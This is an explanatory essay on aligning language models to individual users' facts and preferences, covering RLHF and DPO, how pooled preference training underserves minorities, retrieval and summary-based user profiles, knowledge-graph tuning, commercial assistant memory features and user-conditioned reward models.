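# Aligning language models to one person's facts and preferences, in recommendation and household robots

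## What it means to align a model to one person

Personalised alignment means making an AI model's behaviour fit the facts and preferences of one user. Ordinary alignment, the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, fits the model's behaviour to the combined judgements of many people. The difference matters when the right answer depends on who is asking, but it hardly matters for many requests, since nearly everyone wants code that runs and translations that are correct.

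If a user with a severe peanut allergy asks an assistant for nearby Thai restaurants, a list of the best-reviewed places is not enough, though it would suit almost anyone else. Similarly, a robot told to put away the shirts on a bedroom floor cannot work out where they go from general knowledge about shirts. Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) point out in *TidyBot*, a study of a tidying robot, that one person wants shirts in a dresser drawer, another on a shelf and a third hanging in a closet.

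The allergy case has a real precedent. *Sparks of Artificial General Recommender (AGR)* (2023) reprints a conversation in which a user asked ChatGPT for restaurants in Columbus, Ohio, mentioning a severe nut allergy, and then said they liked walnuts and peanut butter. ChatGPT suggested places to match those tastes, but when the user asked, it correctly identified both foods as nuts to avoid. The user was clearly trying to trick the model, which is now long out of date. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) illustrates its benchmark with a newer example of the same failure, in which an assistant stores a peanut allergy and in a later session recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

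### Facts and preferences

A user-specific fact is true of one user or household, and the model cannot know it from public training data. The allergy is one example, and which cup belongs to which child is another. Where the shirts go is a preference, meaning what a user would choose among acceptable options. A fact holds whether or not anyone mentions it, while a preference can be weak or depend on the occasion, and sometimes does not exist until somebody asks about it.

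Researchers often use one word for both facts about a person and that person's preferences. Feng and colleagues list a pollen allergy under "preferences", along with ordinary tastes. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which tests simulated household robots, groups ownership ("my cup"), liking ("my favorite running gear") and personal history (a graduation gift from a grandmother) into one category, "object semantics". The grouping suits the paper's purpose, because in each case the robot has to work out which object a phrase refers to.

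The distinction between facts and preferences matters when the two conflict. *CURATe* (Alberts, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) defines personalised alignment as "consistently remembering and appropriately acting upon relevant context and user-specific information", and focuses on safety-relevant facts such as severe allergies, severe phobias, physical constraints and trauma triggers. In some of its scenarios, a partner or friend badly wants to do something that would harm the user. An allergy limits which options are acceptable before any preferences are traded off, so a system that treats the constraint and the wish as two preferences of similar strength will sometimes recommend the harmful activity.

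The term "proprietary preference" has no settled definition, but it is useful for describing a preference that belongs to one person, household or organisation and is absent from public data. One example is where a particular family keeps its shirts. A widespread preference for short answers would not count, because public data contain plenty of evidence of it.

### How ordinary alignment works

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then pay annotators to read a prompt and two candidate answers and pick the better one. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, observe that these annotators' judgements become the "human preferences" that guide alignment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward a confident tone even when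 the answer is wrong.

To turn choices into a training signal, developers most commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

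Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is about 95%.

A reward model is a network, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, which estimates these hidden scores. Training adjusts it so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. In symbols, it minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected. Developers then train the language model itself, which reinforcement learning calls the policy and writes as π, to produce answers that score well:

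$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

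Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The policy that maximises the objective above has an exact form: it multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by a normalising sum $Z(x)$. Solving that expression for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

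The sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. It is the same for both answers to a prompt, however, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs only the policy, the reference model and the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

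Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the model ranks the rejected answer higher.

Both methods work from a prompt and two answers. Neither loss contains a term for the person who made the choice.

### What pooling does to a minority

Suppose 70% of users always choose short answers and 30% always choose long ones. In the pooled data, the short answer wins 70% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fits this with a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A policy that maximises this reward always gives the short answer, so 30% of users never get the length they prefer.

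The penalty for drifting from the reference model softens this, but does not help much. Suppose the reference model writes short and long answers equally often. With β at 1, the best policy writes short answers 70% of the time. With β at 0.1, it writes a long answer about once in 4,800 replies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe more generally how errors that look minor in the reward can grow large once a policy optimises against it. The policy with β at 1 is also worse for users overall. Because it picks lengths at random regardless of the reader, it gives 42% of users the wrong length on any occasion, against 30% for a policy that always writes short answers. Only information about the particular user can bring the figure below 30%.

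The same gap of 0.85 would appear if there were no minority and every user picked the short answer seven times in ten, so the reward model cannot distinguish the two populations. As Halpern and colleagues put it, standard methods treat conflicting choices as noisy readings of one common truth. Many developers go further and take a majority vote among annotators before training, which removes the 30% from the data. The modelling assumption is also doubtful, because, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out, a model that explains every individual's choices need not explain the population's pooled choices.

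Pooling people's preferences also discards how strongly each person holds them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. As an invented example, suppose 80% of users are high-income, and reading about the grant is worth −1 point to each of them and 10 points to each of the others. Mentioning the grant then gains 1.2 points per user on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so its learned reward is lower than that of leaving the grant out by ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39.

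Their paper proves more generally that, when annotators differ in ways that the reward model's input doesn't include ("hidden context"), Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by its average chance of beating the other candidates. It favours answers that most people find tolerable over answers that some love and others dislike.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether pooled training leaves users well off on average. They describe the single reward model as the utility of a "mythical user" and compare the average benefit from a trained policy with the best that any policy could deliver under the same limits. In the worst case, the shortfall for RLHF grows exponentially with how sharply each person's choices follow their real likes and dislikes. DPO does no better, since it is equivalent to RLHF in their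 analysis. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that DPO doesn't solve the problem because it changes how the reward enters the calculation but leaves open whose preferences count. The worst-case results don't measure the loss in any deployed assistant, but they show that a model trained on everybody's choices need not serve people well on average.

Alignment to user-specific facts fails for a simpler reason, mainly that the information is missing. Annotators who don't know about the allergy will reasonably prefer the restaurant list with the best pad thai, and adding more annotators would not change that. If the prompt mentioned the allergy, nearly all of them would switch to the safe list. With unstated preferences, the training objective is also part of the problem.

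### Borrowing from people who are alike

Engineers had a way of predicting individual taste long before language models. Collaborative filtering predicts one person's choices from the choices of people who resemble them. Film recommenders made it familiar, and a common version is matrix factorisation. Suppose three viewers have rated films, and each entry records how far a rating lies above or below the average:

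| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| Ben | −2 | +2 | −1 |
| Chloe | +1 | −1 | ? |

The method looks for one number per viewer and one per film, such that multiplying the two reproduces the known ratings. In this example, the films can take the values 2, −2 and 1, and the viewers 1, −1 and 0.5. Chloe's missing rating is then 0.5 × 1, or +0.5, so she will probably like Film C a little. The method needs no description of the films. Film C's value came entirely from Ana's and Ben's ratings, and it helps predict Chloe's because her other ratings are proportional to Ana's. Working systems give each viewer and each film a list of numbers, and predict a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. They choose the numbers that minimize the squared error on the known ratings.

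Collaborative filtering has also been used in the home. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 system by Abdo and colleagues that used it to predict where a given person would put things, but they object that such methods need large and expensive collections of other people's preferences.

It also carried over to language models. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user by a list of stances between −1 and 1, one for each quality an answer might have. It scores an answer by multiplying each stance by the answer's rating for that quality and adding the results. For answer length, the 70% have a stance of +1 towards brevity and the 30% have a stance of −1. A short answer rates +1 and a long one −1, so each group gets a positive score for the length it likes. The average stance is 0.4, so a system that knows only the average will write briefly for everyone.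 *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) states the change more generally by adding the user $u$ to the reward, so that $r(x,y)$ becomes $r(x,y,u)$. It adds that one user seldom supplies enough feedback to learn from, which is why it helps to pool feedback from people with similar tastes, much as recommenders do.

Chloe's similarity to Ana is decent evidence of which films Chloe will like, but almost no evidence of whether she can eat peanuts or which shoes in the hall are hers. A system has to get facts like these from Chloe or her household.

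### The demand for personalisation

Guan and colleagues call personalised alignment "the missing piece" for language models in real use. They argue that current training produces the same behaviour for everyone. For example, an assistant asked what happens after death surveys biology and the world's religions, when one user would have preferred the medical evidence and another the comfort of scripture. They also make the political argument that values are often impossible to compare on one scale, and that whoever sets a single target for alignment risks imposing their own values on all users. They formalise the socially preferred behaviour as the average of what each person would prefer. This makes current practice look somewhat better than it is, because an average would still include long answers 30% of the time, while the worked example shows how readily they disappear under optimisation.

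*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on individual preferences should replace training on pooled ones. The paper compares pooling to making one size of shoe for all humans, and calls the result "preference mediocrity". If 60% of annotators like directness and 40% like careful caveats, the model learns directness. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. A simple calculation supports the argument. If each of three traits splits 70 to 30 and the traits are independent, a model built to majority taste matches only about 34% of users on all three.

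Her claim that personalisation benefits minorities without making anyone else worse off holds only if the system classifies its users correctly, since a person it wrongly places in the minority is served less well than under the common default. She also cites improvements of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of text classification and generation. LaMP measures how well a model reproduces a person's labels and wording, so these results don't show that the person is better served.

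Both works limit personalisation. Guan and colleagues accommodate personal taste only within the bounds of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and Gârbacea would keep factual accuracy and safety-critical information the same for everyone. The peanut allergy complicates this division. The rule against recommending food that will injure the user is universal, but nobody can apply it without a fact about this user. Respecting such facts therefore doesn't require going beyond common standards, but respecting preferences does, because the common standard leaves the choice between drawer and closet open.

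The case for keeping a common standard is respectable, and Gârbacea states it most fully here, though she does so in order to answer it. Models trained on pooled preferences already serve hundreds of millions of people, and further gains may not justify the cost and complexity of tailoring. Shared behaviour gives users consistent expectations and fair treatment, and it gives auditors and regulators one system to examine, whereas billions of individually adapted models would each have their own ways of failing. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never seen the alternative, and that personalisation within fixed bounds can keep the standards that matter. The case for a common standard is stronger than she allows. Halpern and colleagues accept that pooled training has worked well on tasks where annotators largely agree. When a system has no information about a user, the majority's choice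 is also the best guess. In the example of answer lengths, no other choice had a failure rate below 30%. A voting rule that favours what most people find acceptable is a reasonable way to choose a default, and the dispute is over what a system should do once it has information about the user.

Researchers take several approaches to aligning a model to one person. The least intrusive is to keep one shared model and give it information about the user, either from a user profile (a stored description) or from a memory of the user's past remarks. Others would change the model for each user, either by training an adapter (a small set of extra weights) for that person or by model editing, which alters one fact or behaviour in the weights and should leave the rest unchanged. People who build recommenders tend to trust behaviour, such as clicks and purchases, more than what users say about themselves.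 In household robotics, a popular approach is to infer a general rule from a few examples. A system can also ask the user, but this takes the user's time and patience. Some researchers would limit personalisation because they fear manipulation and assistants that only confirm what their users already believe.

These camps disagree about where to store knowledge of a person, whether what people say or what they do is better evidence of what they want, and how much effort a system may require from users before it is useful. They also disagree about whether one mechanism can handle both an allergy, where a nearly right answer is dangerous, and the choice of a drawer for shirts, where a guess is good enough. Two empirical questions affect all the camps. The first is whether models act on the information they have about a user, which the pad thai example gives reason to doubt. The second is whether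 methods that work with simulated users, invented people who stand in for real ones in training and testing, also work with real users.

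## The case for telling one shared model about each user

A shared model that receives information about the user in its input can use it from the very next request, because nobody has to train anything. When the information is text, the user can read it, correct mistakes and delete whatever they would rather not share. The text can also be reused with a different model, whereas an adapter fits only the model it was trained for. Operators also have reason to prefer a shared model when they serve many users. Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023) argue in *LaMP* that fine-tuning a separate model for each user would take a great deal of computing, and that storing and serving millions or billions of them would take more. This argument is weaker against small adapters, but a paragraph of text is still smaller than an adapter and much easier to inspect.

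Systems of this kind differ mainly in how much structure they give the information, from an unedited history to a graph of separate facts.

### From raw history to retrieval

Pasting all of a user's past conversations into the prompt discards nothing, but the model must then process the whole history for every request. In their survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider this impractical even now that models accept very long inputs.

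A long history may not help anyway. In *POPI*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a small model (Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters) four examples of a user's past choices between explanations of scientific topics, totalling about 3,175 tokens, or word fragments. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the resulting answers to the same model's unpersonalised ones 49% of the time, so the history made no measurable difference. Larger models did better with this kind of material, reaching 72% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. But irrelevant history can be much worse than none. In role-play conversations, where the past choices had little to do with the new request, Claude's rate with raw history was 14%.

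Retrieval reduces both the cost and the irrelevance by selecting a few items for each request. Salemi and colleagues proposed it for personalising language models when they introduced the LaMP benchmark. A user profile in LaMP is a list of the user's past inputs and outputs, such as a journalist's articles and the headlines they wrote for them. For a new input $x$, the system forms a search query $\phi_q(x)$, a retriever $R$ finds the $k$ best-matching items in the profile $P_u$, and a template $\phi_p$ combines them with the input:

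$$\bar{x} = \phi_p\big(x,\; R(\phi_q(x),\, P_u,\, k)\big)$$

The model then answers $\bar{x}$ instead of $x$. The retrievers compared included one that matches words, one that compares vectors representing meaning, and one that returns the latest items. Across the benchmark, retrieval improved scores by an average of 12.2% with an off-the-shelf model and 23.5% with one shared model fine-tuned to use the retrieved items.

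Part of this improvement has nothing to do with the user. The fine-tuned results include a useful control, in which the model saw a random item from anybody's profile:

| Task and measure | No examples | Random item from any user | Tuned retrieval from the user's own profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which paper an author will cite (accuracy) | 0.518 | 0.539 | 0.734 |
| Tagging films (accuracy) | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.556 |
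| Email subject lines (word overlap) | 0.379 | 0.473 | 0.587 |
| Paraphrasing tweets (word overlap) | 0.509 | 0.510 | 0.528 |

For email subject lines, a stranger's example accounts for nearly half of the gain, probably because it shows the model what a subject line looks like. For citations, about nine-tenths of the gain depends on the author's own papers. Tweet paraphrasing hardly improves.

The main objection to retrieval is that it can miss important facts about the user. A retriever selects items that resemble the request, and "Thai restaurants nearby" resembles an old remark about green curry more than a note about an allergy. Suppose a retriever finds the allergy for 95% of the requests that need it. Someone who asks about food every day would get an answer that doesn't account for the allergy about 18 times a year.

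Researchers have responded by training the retriever on whether an item improves the final answer. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) reports that this beat the previous best results on six of LaMP's seven tasks, with an average improvement of 5.5% across the benchmark. None of those tasks involves a rare fact with serious consequences, so the result is only weak evidence that the method would handle allergies well. A simpler remedy is to keep such facts in a short profile that accompanies every request.

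### Written profiles and learned summaries

A language model usually writes the profile by summarising the user's history. *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023) combined such summaries with retrieved items, using an answering model that could accept only 512 tokens of input.

Summaries lose detail, and they are written before anyone knows what later requests will need. In experiments with scientific explanations, Chen and colleagues found that an ordinary summary of about 536 tokens did no better than the raw history, with a win rate of 47%. They therefore trained the summariser on how useful its summaries were.

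The POPI system has two models, which all users share. The summariser turns signals about the user, such as past choices, into a summary $z$. The generator then generates an answer from $z$ and a new request $x$. Training uses the DPO loss, $\ell$, except that the generator's probability of an answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$, becomes $\pi(y \mid x, z)$. The reference model still receives only the request.

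A summary scores well if it shifts the generator towards the answer the user preferred and away from the one they rejected. The generator stays frozen during this stage. Because the summary is sampled text, the loss cannot train the summariser by ordinary gradient descent, so Chen and colleagues use reinforcement learning. The summariser writes eight summaries for each user, each summary receives the reward $-\ell$, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A KL penalty keeps the summariser close to its original way of writing. An optional second stage fine-tunes the shared generator to make better use of the summaries.

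With the generator still frozen, training the summariser shortened its summaries for scientific explanations from 536 tokens to 53 and raised the win rate from 47% to 64%. The win rate also rose from 58% to 81% for media reviews and from 39% to 55% for role-play. When Chen and colleagues prompted the untrained summariser to write similarly short summaries, its win rate stayed at 48%, so brevity alone does not explain the improvement. For a user with the persona of a child, the trained summariser's summary included a request for "child-centric language and simple definitions". The personas were synthetic, so these win rates are limited evidence about real users.

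The summaries also worked with models that were not used in training. Across eight of these, including commercial ones, the average win rate was 71% for explanations and 80% for reviews, compared with 63% for both using raw history. This is good evidence that a written profile can move between models, but there were exceptions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote better explanations from the raw history than from the summary (79% against 71%), and Claude 4 Sonnet's role-play was worse with the summary than with no information at all (38%). How well the summaries transferred also depended on the training method. When the researchers trained a smaller summariser and generator in alternation, the summaries grew to about 2,000 tokens, and the win rate with the original generator fell to 17%.

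Summarising users' preferences seems to lose only a modest amount of useful detail. On a dataset of forum discussions, a fine-tuned generator identified the preferred answer 74.6% of the time when it read users' full signals, and 71.1% when it read POPI's summaries, which were about a ninth as long. Chen and colleagues suspect that the summariser drops details that a fine-tuned generator could use but the frozen one could not.

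User-specific facts are more exposed to this kind of loss because training rewards the summariser only for content that helps predict the choices in its training data. If an allergy affects none of those choices, mentioning it brings no reward, and the summariser tends to learn to leave it out. Chen and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from the objective and is a good reason to store such facts separately from a learned summary.

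Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, train a model that infers a profile from past conversations and then rewrites the user's new request to suit it. The assistant that receives the rewritten request stays unchanged. In their main comparison, adding the conversation history to the prompt raised a judge model's score for personalisation from 5.41 to 6.94, but lowered its score for task completion from 8.48 to 7.89. The rewriter scored 7.20 for personalisation and 8.26 for task completion. Even with GPT-5.2, a capable model, as the assistant, their best rewriter raised personalisation from 7.66 to 8.66 but slightly lowered task completion, from 8.53 to 8.24.

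### Knowledge Graph Tuning

A knowledge graph records facts more precisely than a prose summary, because it stores each one as a triple of an entity, a relation and a second entity. *Knowledge Graph Tuning* (Sun, Du and Chen, 2024) personalises a model by changing triples in the user's own graph. Its method, KGT, is the clearest published procedure for handling user-specific facts.

In the KGT paper's example, a woman wants an assistant to order food for her vegetarian dog. Her graph starts with general knowledge, including the triple (Dog, Enjoy, Meat). KGT deletes this triple and adds (Dog, Enjoy, Vegetable). The next time she asks for dog food, the model retrieves the new triple and recommends a vegetarian product. She can read both changes and undo them.

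Let $q$ be the user's query, $a$ the answer that the user's feedback supplies, and $z$ a triple in the graph $\mathcal{G}$. The probability that the model gives the user's answer is then

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{G}} P(a \mid q, z)\, P(z \mid q)$$

$P(z \mid q)$ is the probability of retrieving a triple, and $P(a \mid q, z)$ is the probability of reasoning from that triple to the user's answer. The weights stay fixed, so only changing the graph can raise the total.

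Suppose, as an invented example, that the graph holds two triples about dogs, and the model retrieves (Dog, Enjoy, Meat) with probability 0.8 and (Dog, Is, Animal) with probability 0.2. It recommends vegetarian food with probability 0.05 after reading the first and 0.1 after reading the second. The total probability of a vegetarian recommendation is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.06. If the vegetable triple replaces the meat one, the model retrieves it just as often because the relation is the same. If the model then recommends vegetarian food with probability 0.9 after reading it, the total rises to 0.74.

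KGT does not maximise this sum directly. It works with a lower bound on the logarithm:

$$\log P(a \mid q) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\log P(a \mid q, z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(z)\,\|\,P(z \mid q)\big)$$

$Q$ is a distribution over the triples that the user's feedback supports. The expectation is high when those triples lead to the right answer, and the KL divergence is small when the model tends to retrieve the same triples. In the invented example, putting all of $Q$ on the vegetable triple gives a bound of log(0.9 × 0.8) = log 0.72, just below the true value of log 0.74.

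To build $Q$, KGT asks the language model for $K$ relations that could connect the entity in the query to the entity in the answer. Sun and colleagues use five. Each resulting triple gets equal weight, and the objective becomes a loss over this candidate set $\mathcal{H}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{H}} \log\big[P(a \mid q, z)\, P(z \mid q)\big]$$

The language model supplies both probabilities. For retrieval, KGT prompts the model for the kind of information about the query's entity that is needed, and reads off the probability it assigns to each relation. Only triples in the graph that begin with that entity can have a probability above zero. For reasoning, KGT gives the model the query and one triple, and reads off the probability of the user's answer. Neither step needs back-propagation, the gradient calculation that makes training compute-intensive.

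The quickest way to fix one answer would be to delete every triple that begins with "Dog" and add the best candidate. That would also delete (Dog, Is, Animal), which other queries may need. KGT therefore changes as little as it can:

1. It ranks the candidates, and the existing triples that begin with the same entity, by $P(a \mid q, z)$.
2. It adds the candidate with the highest probability and stops if the loss is below a threshold.
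3. Otherwise it removes the existing triple with the lowest probability and checks again.
4. It goes on adding and removing in turn until the loss is low enough or no triples remain to try.

As written, the loss is infinite while any of the five candidates is missing from the graph, so a working version presumably needs some smoothing. The paper also describes the stopping point more simply, as the moment when the model produces the user's answer.

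Sun and colleagues compared KGT with fine-tuning and four model-editing methods. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, KGT made the user's answer more probable than the original one in 94.6% of cases, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. For reworded questions, the figures were 86.9% and 54.7%. They report that KGT reduced latency by up to 84% and GPU memory use by up to 77%. The memory figure comes from the same Llama model, on which KGT used 15.9 gigabytes and the editing method that used the most memory took 69.5. KGT was not always faster, since that editing method took 0.13 seconds per update and KGT took 0.15. These latency and memory figures cover only making a change, and a system that uses a graph also has to consult it for every later answer.

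The main weakness is the test data. Both datasets consist of false statements, of the kind that would put a famous landmark in the wrong city, and the "user" is someone who insists on them. The tests are demanding because the model has to override what it learned in training, but they are too easy in that every question asks about the altered fact, in either the original or different words. A person with an allergy needs the model to recall it when the question is about something else.

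KGT's retrieval rule would miss a user's peanut allergy in a request for Thai restaurants. The request mentions neither the user nor peanuts, so the triple (User, Allergic to, Peanut) would have a retrieval probability of zero unless the system treated the user as an entity in every request. In the dog example, the new triple describes dogs in general, so it would mislead the model if the woman asked what to feed a neighbour's dog. A separate entity for her own dog would fix this.

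### Graph memories since 2024

Later systems build the graph from ordinary conversation and handle changes more carefully. Nguyen and colleagues group KGT with Mem0ᵍ, which adds to its graph as the user talks, reuses matching entries and marks outdated links as invalid. Zep keeps successive versions of a fact so it can still answer questions about the past.

The survey distinguishes three reasons why a new statement may conflict with a stored one. The user's circumstances may have changed, as when they move house. The stored statement may have been wrong from the start. Or both statements may be true in different contexts, as when someone drinks coffee at work and tea at home. KGT replaces one triple with another, which suits a stored statement that was wrong, but could delete a preference that still holds when both statements are true.

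Automatic extraction also introduces mistakes. *HGP* (2026), a memory system that runs on the user's device, has a language model attach a confidence score to each triple it extracts. "I like basketball" scores at least 0.90, while "I've been playing basketball a lot lately" scores between 0.70 and 0.89, because it only implies that the user likes basketball. *PersonalAI* (2025) stores complete statements alongside the triples, which preserves some of the context that the triples lose. Models can also make mistakes when reading the graph. In tests with graphs of people's life events, *Personalized Graph-Empowered Large Language Model for Proactive Information Access* (2026) found that models sometimes matched a query to unrelated earlier information.

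Deletion is difficult because systems derive new statements from old ones. If a user deletes the conversation in which they mentioned a diet, a summary that calls them vegetarian may remain. Linking each statement to its source helps, but Nguyen and colleagues consider it an open question how reliably current systems delete derived statements along with their source.

### How the main assistants remember users

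The companies behind the most widely used assistants describe memory as context for a shared model, and they combine written profiles with retrieval.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024 as a list of saved items, which it wrote mostly when the user asked it to remember something. OpenAI acknowledges in *Dreaming* that these items went stale. A year after the launch, the company added a background process, called dreaming, that builds a current picture of the user from many past chats. *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a much improved version in June 2026. This version revises entries as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement about a past trip. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve free users about fivefold, which partly answers the objection about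 cost. In the company's own tests, quoted in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT adhered to preferences in 71.3% of cases, up from 55.3% in 2025, but still failed to do so in more than a quarter.

Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details. ChatGPT searches the user's history only when past context seems likely to help.

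Anthropic's Claude used to write a summary of a user's chats every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, most users now have a newer system that saves separate topics during the conversation, each of which they can open, edit or delete. On paid plans, Claude can also retrieve information from past chats, and users can see the search in the conversation.

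Google says Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature determines whether custom instructions, past chats or connected Google apps could help with an answer. Android Authority reports that an inbox or photo library is too large for Gemini to read whole, so the system picks out details as needed. If a user asks about tyres, it can find their car model in an email and the tyre size in a photo. The feature is off by default.

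Users can move these memories between assistants. Google's *Make the switch* explains how to move to Gemini by pasting a prompt into another assistant and copying its answer back. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* offers a similar prompt, but calls importing experimental and says that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, objects that the assistant, not the user, put this text together from passing remarks, and that it records what a system inferred the user meant. Being able to read a memory gives users some protection against misinterpretation, provided they check it.

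Deleting a memory is harder than the case for readable text suggests. To remove a saved memory from ChatGPT completely, a user has to delete the memory, the chat where it first came up, and any other file or summary that contains it. In Claude's current system, memory entries remain after the user deletes the conversation that produced them.

The defaults also matter for someone with a peanut allergy. Claude does not store health information unless the user opts in, and an allergy appears to fall under that rule. Claude shows a notice the first time it declines to save something sensitive, so the user can change the setting. ChatGPT may pick up the allergy from past chats, but OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says that ChatGPT does not remember every detail of them. The article recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, such as dietary preferences.

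## The case for changing the model for each user

A written profile affects an answer only if the model uses it, and in a long conversation the model often doesn't. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization*, stated a user's preference once and then filled the conversation with unrelated exchanges. By the eighth turn, fewer than 20% of the answers took any account of the preference. In their example, an assistant is told of a shellfish allergy and still recommends crawfish étouffée and oysters. When they stored the preference in the model's weights instead, that share stayed high for all ten turns, even though the preference appeared nowhere in the conversation.

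Some tastes are also hard to put into a written profile. Most people can pick the better of two drafts without being able to write down the rule they used, and a reward model can learn from those choices. Prompting with a profile also relies on the model's existing ability to respond to such descriptions and does nothing to train it, as Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*.

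The fading matters less for an assistant that adds the profile to every new request, because the profile is then never eight turns back. Huang and colleagues did not test such a system. They cite earlier work in which retrieval showed the same decline, but their own result applies mainly to remarks that a user made once and that were never saved.

### Rewards that depend on the user

Adding the user $u$ to the Bradley–Terry model gives

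$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,u) - r(x,y_2,u)\big)$$

The same two answers can now have opposite rewards for different people, so the preferences of the 30% of users who want long answers are no longer averaged with everyone else's. Choosing what to use as $u$ is hard, because an account number contains no information about a user's taste.

The simplest solution is matrix factorisation again, with a short vector $\lambda_u$ for each user and a vector of features $\phi(x,y)$ for each answer:

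$$r(x,y,u) = \lambda_u \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

Here a network computes the features from the text, so the reward model can score an answer that nobody has rated. Every user's choices help train the features. A new user needs to supply only enough choices to estimate their own vector, which may have ten entries, compared with the network's billions of weights.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced a way to infer such a vector without any training for the new user. In variational preference learning (VPL), an encoder network takes a few of one person's comparisons, $C_u$, and outputs a probability distribution $q$ over a hidden vector $z$, which represents whatever makes this person choose differently from others. Training maximises

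$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C_u)}\big[\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid C_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is high when $z$ explains the person's choices. The second keeps the distribution close to a common starting point $p(z)$, so that two or three comparisons cannot make it extreme. The method needs the same data as ordinary RLHF, plus a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

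A few comparisons can be enough to infer a user's preference. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of users prefer short answers, 30% prefer long ones, and everyone picks their preferred length nine times in ten. After a new user picks the long answer once, the chance that they belong to the 30% rises to 79%. After they pick it a second time, the chance is 97%. Real tastes vary in many more ways than length, so real users have to make more choices.

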